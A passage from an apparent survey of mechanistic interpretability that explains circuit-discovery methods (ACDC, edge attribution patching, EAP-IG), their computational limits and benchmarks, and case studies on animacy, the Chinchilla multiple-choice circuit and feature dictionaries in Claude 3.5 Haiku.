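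Other models may arrange the same computation differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, took pairs of prompts with different correct answers and copied the outputs of a few heads at the last position from one run into the other. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the other prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. That set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture but different random starting points. These numbers are compatible with the original 26 because the experiment covers only the heads that carry the answer at the end, not those that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence.

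He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random seed. All ten finished with accuracy between 91 and 99 per cent. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four and three heads in three, and the smallest set they found in the remaining run had five. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards, while the size of the smallest set they found changed between consecutive checkpoints twelve times.

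## Automated circuit search: what it finds and what people still choose

Wang and colleagues directed every step of their search by hand, from picking the next receiver to deciding when to stop. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several early studies had followed a similar routine. The researchers chose a behaviour, prompts, a score and units, then ran patching experiments to remove every component and connection that didn't matter. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm to do the patching, but researchers still make those initial choices themselves.

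### Why exact search is out of reach

Ideally, such an algorithm would return the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard this and related problems are for MLPs, treating each neuron as a unit. Their problems include the following:

- Find at most *u* neurons that, on their own, give the network's output for a certain input.
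- Find at most *u* neurons whose removal changes that output.
- Find at most *k* neurons whose activations, copied from one input into runs on several others, make the network give the first input's output every time.
- Find at most *k* neurons that include at least one member of every circuit able to produce the behaviour.

All four are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without becoming impractically slow as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The four problems remain hard even for shallow networks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within any fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The first problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. For a single input, researchers can translate it into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist.

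These are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, any efficient method must fail on some networks, but GPT-2 small may not be one of them. Training might produce networks whose small circuits are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, because existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is indirect, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem. The proofs concern individual neurons in MLPs. Every transformer contains MLPs, so the results apply to neuron-level searches in language models, but they are less informative about searches over whole attention heads.

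Some more modest goals are achievable. One is to find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another, an idea that comes from the "grandmother cell" in neuroscience, which responds to a single concept. This is easy, but it shows only what the neurons respond to, not what they do. Another goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. The search removes neurons in a fixed order. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron makes it fail. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, though a great many of them may do nothing.

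Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how a stricter search can still get stuck. In their toy network, the right output is x₂. One component computes x₂, and two others both compute x₁ and cancel each other out. Removing just one of the x₁ components ruins the output, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three, even though the x₂ component is enough on its own. Hadad and colleagues proved that this kind of search doesn't get stuck this way if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary scores don't have that property, since adding a negative name mover to the indirect-object circuit, for example, can lower its logit difference.

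Hadad and colleagues also used verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network's output throughout a continuous range of inputs, instead of only on the examples tested. In an image classifier with 72 filters, this took about 50 minutes per circuit. Ordinary sampling took a quarter of a second, but only 46.5 per cent of the circuits it produced met the same standard. The networks in these experiments had between 8 and 72 components, whereas Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Searches in language models therefore rely on methods without such guarantees.

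### Removing one edge at a time

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed is called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Start with the complete graph and visit its nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge at a time and replace what it carries with the corrupted value.
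4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the reduced graph. If this replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold, τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Return the edges that remain.

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. One test task used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. They included all five types of component in the hand-built circuit.

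ACDC was less successful on the indirect-object task. It missed the negative name movers unless τ was very small, and no threshold recovered them when the experimenters optimised the logit difference instead of KL divergence. Its results also depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and, in one experiment, on the order in which it tried the edges. According to Adolfi and colleagues, ACDC's successes and failures both arise because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which often resemble the ideal circuit but can contain many unnecessary parts.

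### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which becomes slow when there are hundreds of thousands. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score L changes when an edge's activation changes slightly. If an edge carries e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

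effect ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient comes from the clean run. This is a first-order approximation, because it assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from e to e′. The cost is a fixed number of passes through the model, however many edges it has.

The assumption fails when the score has levelled off. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient over m steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. If z and z′ are the numerical vectors for the clean and corrupted prompts' tokens, then

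effect ≈ (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, with the gradients taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1, …, m

An invented example with three edges shows how the methods differ. Edges A, B and C each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score is

L = 3 × min(1, A + B) + C

The first term represents a later component that needs a total of 1 from A and B and ignores any excess. The clean score is 3 + 1 = 4, and the corrupted score is 0.

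Suppose ACDC tries the edges in alphabetical order and removes an edge if corrupting it lowers the score by less than 0.5. Corrupting A leaves the score at 4 because B alone is enough, so ACDC removes A. Corrupting B as well would lower the score to 1, so ACDC keeps B. Corrupting C would lower the score from 4 to 3, so ACDC keeps C too.

EAP computes the gradients on the clean prompt, where A + B is 2. A slight change in A or B has no effect there, so both gradients are 0. The gradient for C is 1. EAP-IG with five steps computes the gradients with all three edges set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn. The gradient for A is 3 at the first two steps, where A + B is below 1, and 0 at the other three, so its average is 6/5 = 1.2. The average for B is also 1.2.

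| Edge | True effect of corrupting it alone | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | removed |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | kept |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | kept |

ACDC's circuit of B and C scores 4, so its faithfulness is 1, but it omits A. If ACDC had tried removing B first, it would have returned A and C. EAP ranks C highest, even though a circuit with only C scores 1 and a circuit with only A scores 3. EAP-IG detects both A and B, but a researcher who kept only its top two edges would have a circuit with two copies of the same signal and a faithfulness of 3/4.

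Better gradients cannot solve the whole problem. Corrupting A or B alone has a true effect of zero, but corrupting both lowers the score by 3. Wu and Barez point out that any method that scores edges separately ignores such combinations.

### Searching for animacy in four models

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle used these tools to search for a circuit that handles animacy, which is whether something is alive, sentient or capable of intentional action. They took the concept from linguistics, where researchers have found that animacy affects word order and grammar in many languages, and that people tend to interpret the animate noun as the one performing the action. They also cite evidence from cognitive science and neuroscience that people perceive and remember animate and inanimate things differently. This research gave them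 a reason to look for the distinction, but no prediction about which components would handle it or by what steps.

The researchers built minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one word, from passive sentences that stop before the last noun. "The victim was examined by the" should end with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" should end with an inanimate cause. GPT 5.4 supplied the nouns and verbs, and the researchers checked them. Llama 3.3 70B then rated how plausible each prompt was. Of 20,000 pairs, 16,305 passed, and 9,532 of those had words that were single tokens in every model studied.

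No single word is the right answer to such a prompt, so the score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. A model passed a pair if the score was positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B passed between 45 and 50 per cent of the pairs, where random guessing would give 25 per cent. Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs that each model passed, and used 500 clear cases for the search and the rest for testing. The circuits therefore explain only the models' successes, which were slightly less common than their failures.

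The researchers ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74 per cent of its edges, and the other models' circuits contained between 7 and 13 per cent. Random sets of edges of the same size recovered almost nothing. Repeating the search with different samples of pairs gave nearly the same circuits. Removing just the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models. These results are strong evidence that the edges matter within this task.

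The circuits perform worse outside the task. Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentences from BLiMP, a standard collection of English sentence pairs, and on prompts whose answers were names instead of common nouns. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's accuracy on the hardest combination for comparison.

| Model | New sentences, same nouns | Same sentences, names | New sentences, names | Full model: new sentences, names |
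|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

Most of the circuits still worked when only one thing changed. When both changed, all of them did far worse than the full models, so other parts of the models must also help process animacy. Qwen's circuit is by far the smallest, which may be why it did so badly on new sentences.

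The search also produced a rough account of what the components do. The two kinds of verb are already distinct in the representations that enter the first layer, and the first MLP seems to prepare this information for later MLPs, which influence the choice of noun more directly. Attention heads attend to mostly the same words in both prompts. Punzo and colleagues call this interpretation preliminary and did not identify the features involved. Their account is much less detailed than the step-by-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect objects.

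### Different circuits for the same task

The uneven transfer of the animacy circuits is fairly typical. In one series of task variants that Rai and colleagues compared in May 2026, transfer fades gradually. The prompts come from the task about objects in boxes and differ in which object the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits also declined with distance, from at least 0.60 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. It is hard to say where in this series one mechanism ends and another begins. On a task about completing repeated sequences, however, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants.

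The number of circuits can even depend on how similar two must be for the researcher to count them as one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B with operands of one to eight digits, giving 64 combinations of lengths. Sun scored every edge for each combination and grouped combinations whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This produced about five families, such as sums whose operands have the same number of digits. A cut-off of 0.4 produced only one family, and as the cut-off approached 1, each of the 64 combinations became its own family.

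The five families probably reflect something in the model. A plot that does not use the cut-off shows similar groups, and the model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer operand came second instead of first. But the number of circuits one counts for addition depends partly on the choice of 0.6 as the cut-off.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (June 2026) studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Using ACDC on five Pythia models, they extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and frequency condition.

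The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only with one kind of token also helped on the other, so the differences don't by themselves show that the model handles rare words in a special way. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition returned different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC draws from a pool of interchangeable circuits. They compare this to degeneracy in biology, where parts with different structures can perform the same function.

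A test that finds no difference might be unable to detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for the two rules, and their procedure detected two mechanisms. The procedure could still have missed differences at particular token positions or between features inside a component.

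These findings limit what overlap between circuits can show, though they are compatible with the seven pairs of variants in which Rai and colleagues found no transfer in either direction. Both groups treat a circuit's performance on the other condition as better evidence than edge overlap. But some evaluations of performance keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, which could make almost any circuit seem to transfer.

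### Models whose circuits are known

Nobody has a list of the correct edges in an ordinary language model. The hand-built circuits that researchers use as references are incomplete, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge. Several groups have therefore built models whose mechanisms are known in advance.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two such models, one that reverses a list and one that tracks the proportion of a certain symbol. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs. Corrupted inputs are usually the better choice in a language model, so the settings that work on a compiled model may not be the right ones elsewhere.

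InterpBench is a collection of small models trained to carry out known computations. The training makes them somewhat more like ordinary networks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model with a known circuit for the indirect-object task and included it in a broader benchmark, *MIB*. They also tested searches on four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions.

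For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size, starting at 0.1 per cent of the edges, and calculate two scores from the curve. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including by making the same mistakes, and the best possible score is zero.

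*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports results for standard methods and for new ones from three teams. The score for the known circuit is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random edge inside the circuit above a random edge outside it.

| Method | Replacement values | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance on indirect objects, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
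|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | from contrasting prompts | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP | averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP | from contrasting prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | from contrasting prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | from contrasting prompts | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All the methods easily beat a random ranking. EAP with averages is much worse than the others at matching GPT-2 small, but second best at finding the right edges in the model where they are known. The second result comes from one model with one known circuit, so the comparison proves little on its own, but it gives some reason to doubt that the most faithful method is also the best at finding the true mechanism.

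The new methods brought modest gains on the ordinary models. One team averaged the edge scores from several methods and got a performance ratio of 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others. Its method had the lowest distance on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Neither team has a result for the model with the known circuit.

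*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether faithfulness scores can identify the better of two circuits. The study ran four search methods on four tasks with hand-built circuits, including indirect objects, and scored the resulting circuits by KL divergence. It compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more edges. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. The worse circuit received the better score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative, but it is an unreliable way to choose between two particular circuits.

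For ten InterpBench models, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping some of the known circuit's parts for parts outside it. When they replaced the signals from parts left out of a circuit with values from other prompts, rivals rarely scored better than the known circuit. When they used zeros instead, the score was sometimes a very poor guide to which circuit was right. In one model, the rival scored better in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and those rivals agreed with the intact model 61 percentage points less often on average than the known circuit did.

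Geng and colleagues argue that replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates these artificial inputs. As evidence, they selected 100 cases where the worse circuit consistently scored better and restored some of the intact model's signals. The better circuit then scored better in 96 of them.

Their own measure has a weakness, because it tests agreement with the intact model while replacing the excluded signals with values from other prompts. It also counts only the top answer, whereas KL divergence compares all the output probabilities, so some disagreements may not be errors. That could explain many of the close cases, but hardly a gap of 61 points.

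### Where the hypothesis enters

ACDC does not require its users to propose an algorithm first, so the result can surprise them. In an early application, researchers used it to study how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she", and the circuit passed through token positions they had not expected to matter.

Automated search still relies on assumptions about the task, which are built into the prompts and the score. Mueller and colleagues note of their own benchmark that if the contrasting prompt for an indirect-object sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. They add that "the metric defines the task" too. In the animacy study, Punzo and colleagues compared several scores before choosing one, and decided that "animate" would mean a person. A search with animals as the animate nouns might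 have found different edges, and the algorithm would not have flagged that possibility.

Rai and colleagues' method of grouping prompts automatically still requires these choices, because it relies on edge scores, which depend on a contrasting prompt and a measure of the right answer.

Wu and Barez search for the circuit behind a single answer, so they do not need a dataset that represents a task. For questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they found circuits with 1.3 per cent of the edges that recovered about 60 per cent of the model's performance. EAP-IG worked badly when they applied it directly to one question. On astronomy questions, it needed about a quarter of all the edges to beat a random selection. They got better results by also searching on paraphrases of the question and keeping the best circuit.

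Even for a single question, Wu and Barez had to write a corrupted version without the key clue and choose a score. On one marketing question, corrupting the prompt changed the model's score by only 0.12, from −0.04 to −0.16, while the circuit scored 0.10. Dividing by such a small difference gave a faithfulness of 2.15. They therefore devised another measure, which is 1 minus the relative gap between the circuit's score and the model's, with a minimum of 0. The same circuit's faithfulness was 0 on this measure.

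## Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla: circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

Until mid-2023, researchers had worked out detailed circuits only in small models such as GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model about 600 times larger. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The study remains a good guide to which difficulties grow with a model's size, although newer models have long overtaken Chinchilla.

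### Choosing the letter, not knowing the answer

The questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. In one prompt, the question is when Marx thought religion would disappear. Four options labelled (A) to (D) follow, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (". The model has to identify the correct option, the one about a socialist revolution, and then output its letter, C. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the model finds the letter.

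They chose this part because a short algorithm can describe it, as in earlier successful circuit studies, and because only the largest Chinchilla model could do it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26 per cent when it had to give the letter, barely above chance, but 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of each option instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 and 65 per cent. The researchers also wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches the word fragment "concent". The smaller models spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned that a letter comes next but not which one.

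The researchers suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training text rather than inherently hard. Later models support this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports one with only 1.5 billion parameters that could answer such questions.

Chinchilla used largely the same components for the questions about word fragments as for MMLU, which is good evidence that the team had found the model's general way of choosing an answer letter. It also means that the circuit doesn't explain the model's knowledge, such as how it connects Marx with revolution.

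### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, which makes 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers used six MMLU topics on which it did particularly well. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a single run is enough to calculate what each one contributes directly to the logits, if one treats the final rescaling as fixed:

direct effect = W f / r

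Here f is the component's output, r is the rescaling factor and W converts a vector into logits for A, B, C and D. The researchers then subtracted the average of the four logits. For example, if a component adds 1.0 to the logit for C and 0.2 to each of the others, the average is 0.4 and its net effect on C is 0.6. Like the logit difference, this score is zero for components that raise all the candidate answers' logits equally. In this task, these are the components that make the model answer with a letter. The team had noticed several of them while exploring and left them out.

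Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1 per cent of the model's components, accounted for 80 per cent of the summed positive direct effect. This figure leaves out components that have a negative direct effect on the correct letter. Because it is a share of direct effect rather than of the model's performance, it is not comparable with the faithfulness targets of automated searches.

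To check these components, the researchers took two questions with different correct answers, say B and D, patched one component at a time from the second question into the first, and measured how much D gained. The results matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less in this test, and nearly all 45 had a negative effect when the letter they should have promoted was B. The researchers could not explain either result, though self-repair may have distorted the measurements.

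Patching all 45 components at once worked much better. The model mostly switched to the second question's letter and recovered most of its usual accuracy. So the 45 components carry the answer, but only over the last steps, like the few heads that He and colleagues found at the end of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit.

The researchers sorted the heads by where they attend from the final position. "Correct letter" heads attend to the right option's label. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one letter whatever the answer is, "uniform" heads attend to all four letters, and "amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information already there. The boundaries between these groups are unclear. Most of the 13 MLPs also favour one or two particular letters, so Chinchilla's score depends partly on components that follow no general rule for choosing a letter.

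### The correct letter heads

One might expect the model to copy each letter onto its option's text and then read the letter off the right option, much as an induction head would. The attention patterns contradicted this, because the heads attend to the labels themselves. A label comes before its option's text, so nothing stored at "C" can depend on what option C says. Lieberum and colleagues proposed this account instead:

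1. Heads called content gatherers attend from the final position to the end of the right option's text, and bring back information about which option it is.
2. A correct letter head turns this into a query for "a label" and, more specifically, "the third label".
3. The key at each label encodes its place in the list, so the third label gets most of the attention.
4. The value at that label encodes the letter itself, and the head raises that letter's logit.

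The hypothesis came from earlier circuit research and from the attention patterns, and owed nothing to neuroscience. To test it, the researchers first had to isolate the part of the queries and keys that distinguishes one label from another. They split each query into the average query q̄ and a remainder q′, and each key into k̄ and k′:

(q̄ + q′) · (k̄ + k′) = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k̄ + q′ · k′

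Only the last term contained significant information about the right letter. Using 1,024 prompts, they found the three directions in which q′ and k′ varied most. Attention patterns calculated from only the coordinates along these directions worked as well as those calculated from the full vectors.

The three-dimensional result is partly expected, because the averages for four letters, measured from their common centre, always fit into three dimensions. But the queries also varied in the same directions as the keys, and the discarded variation did not matter, neither of which was guaranteed.

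In the head with the largest direct effect, 40.62, the keys for the four letters form a tetrahedron. For example, the keys could be A = (1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, −1), C = (−1, 1, −1) and D = (−1, −1, 1). If the query for C equals C's key, its dot product is 3 with C's key and −1 with each of the others. If all the attention goes to the four labels, C receives e³ / (e³ + 3e⁻¹), or about 95 per cent.

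If these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", they should still work when the labels change. The researchers altered the prompts and again compared the compressed attention with the full version.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | no significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | no significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | compressed attention recovered a third to a half of the loss |
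| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute |

"Loss" here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. The test with numbers is little help in understanding the compression, since the model could hardly do the task. The test with random letters is more informative: the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter. In the invented example, halving the query and all the keys changes the dot products to 0.75 and −0.25, and C's share of the attention falls to 48 per cent. The head still attends most to the right label, but by a much smaller margin.

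The heads use both a label's place in the list and something specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers wrote the algorithm as a few lines of code, but warned that names such as "item number" were only roughly right. They thought the details the code left out would probably matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C, D. They also could not rule out a second algorithm, in which each label encodes whether the correct option has already appeared. One head, 30.45, may work this way.

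### Later studies of the same task

Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a possible reason for the trouble with random letters. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, a single head in layer 24 encoded the choice among A, B, C and D. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's position and layer 29 its symbol. They saw the late switch in only two of the three models they examined closely, so this explanation may not apply to Chinchilla.

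In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked earlier in the prompt, in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's choice from the residual stream. The classifiers could identify the winning option's position right after the last option, before the word "Answer", but could identify its letter only near the end. When the letters were shuffled and the options left in place, the early classifiers could still identify the winning position but not the new letter. This fits the "Nth item" account well. It also suggests that analyzing the final position, as most of the Chinchilla experiments did, begins after the model has made its decision.

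Models may not rely on position alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which examines how models retrieve an item that the text has paired with another, proposes that they also search by the paired word and use a direct pointer to the item. Not every model has heads that fit the description neatly, either. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) used prompts that hint at one of the letters and found heads in Gemma and Llama models that mostly attend to the hinted letter, but no heads in Qwen-14B met its criterion.

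Two years after the Chinchilla study, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features to study the same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). When the model was asked what year the Second World War ended, "correct answer" features were active around the option "1945", and a fairly small set of heads attended there. The researchers could not trace in any depth how the model computes those features, and so how it knows the answer, because the relevant inputs lay in the part of the activations that their dictionary did not capture.

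### What computing power solves, and what it does not

AI Frontiers' essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the Chinchilla study as evidence that circuit analysis will not scale. It objects that the work took months, and that the components it found did worse after a slight change of format. More computing power or better software would shorten the work but would not reduce the drop in performance.

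GPT-2 small has about 10,000 pairs of heads and Chinchilla has about 13 million. Each run of Chinchilla also takes roughly 600 times as much computation, so testing every pair would take about 760,000 times as much as in GPT-2 small. Researchers can avoid most of this computation with shortcuts, such as reading all the direct effects from one run or estimating effects from gradients.

Model size may not determine how many heads a circuit needs. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads one at a time until performance on the indirect-object task had fallen by 80 per cent. This took three heads in Pythia-6.9B but one in Qwen2.5-7B, where groups of heads share their keys and values. However, the models also differ in training, and none has more than 7 billion parameters. Removing one shared set of values also disrupts several heads at once, so a low count does not mean the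 computation is simple.

Head-level searches have worked in other models of Chinchilla's size. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a 2024 study by Todd and colleagues, who extracted compact representations of a task from a few heads in models of up to 70 billion parameters. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (October 2025), Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues examined how Llama-70B picks an item from a list. They took the queries of certain heads from a prompt asking for the fruit and inserted them into a prompt that listed different items and asked for the vehicle. The model then chose the fruit in the new list. Across object categories, such transfers worked 86 per cent of the time.

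In these heads, the query encodes the criterion and the keys encode what each item is. Lieberum and colleagues had speculated that Chinchilla's content gatherers match the question to the options in a similar way. In a multiple-choice version of the task, ablating 45 heads reduced accuracy from 100 to 0.4 per cent, while ablating random heads did not reduce it. An accuracy of 0.4 per cent is far below chance, so the ablation may have destroyed more than the ability to choose an option.

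This explanation is also partial. The same heads transferred criteria about nationality only 50 per cent of the time and criteria about rhyme only 4 per cent. The transfer almost never worked when the question came before the list, because the model then mostly marks the matching item as it reads and retrieves that mark later. Sen Sharma and colleagues organised their account by Marr's three levels and took the idea of a "filter" from programming. These ideas helped them describe the mechanism, but they had to vary the prompts to find where it stopped applying.

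A head may also have several roles. Lieberum and colleagues warned that their labels applied only to the kind of prompt they had tested. *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all of 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1 per cent when each followed a statement of harmful intent. The heads that normally select the right answer also respond to features connected with harm and refusal, which often drew their attention to the wrong option. Intervening on one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. A researcher who had studied only ordinary questions would have had no reason to look for this second role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for investigating attention heads, modelled on displays of how a unit behaves across the full range of text.

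Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied the largest model in this group of studies, which has 405 billion parameters, and began with a complete proposed algorithm. For *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, they wrote stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, and asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds. This type of task comes from psychology, where it tests whether someone can keep track of another person's beliefs. The algorithm numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, finds the number of the right drink, and then retrieves its name.

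Suppose the answer is "coffee" in one story and "tea" in another that reverses the order of the characters and containers. If the model is carrying a number at the final position, copying the residual stream there from the second story into the first should produce "beer", the other drink in the first story. In Llama-3-70B, copying at layers between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying after layer 56 produced "tea". Since neither story on its own leads to "beer", the result is strong evidence for the numbering. Prakash and colleagues also analysed Llama-3.1-405B. They patched the residual stream rather than individual heads, so they located the steps of the algorithm without identifying the components that carry them out.

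For each of these large models, researchers chose a task with a right answer they could define and relevant details they could change one at a time. Lieberum and colleagues point out that they could measure a feature's effect only if they knew how to vary that feature. To find the circuit for giving sound advice, a researcher would first have to identify two prompts that differ only in the soundness of the advice they call for.

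## Addition and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku: searching with learned features

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that works from a single prompt without a contrasting one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph of the features active on a prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the previous October. The method still requires several assumptions.

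### Training a dictionary of features

The best-known kind of sparse dictionary, the second model that supplies the features, is the sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations a, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

a = f(W_enc x)

x̂ = W_dec a

The encoder W_enc has a direction for detecting each feature, and the decoder W_dec has the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. The function f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so the dictionary learns to reconstruct each input from a few features.

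An autoencoder shows which features are present at some point in the model, but not how an MLP computed them. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons.

Suppose a transcoder with two features receives the vector (2, 1). The first feature detects the direction (1, −1), so its value is 2 − 1 = 1. The second detects (0.2, 0.1), so its value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first feature is active. It contributes (0, 3), so the transcoder predicts an output of (0, 3). If the MLP's real output is (0.5, 3), the error is (0.5, 0).

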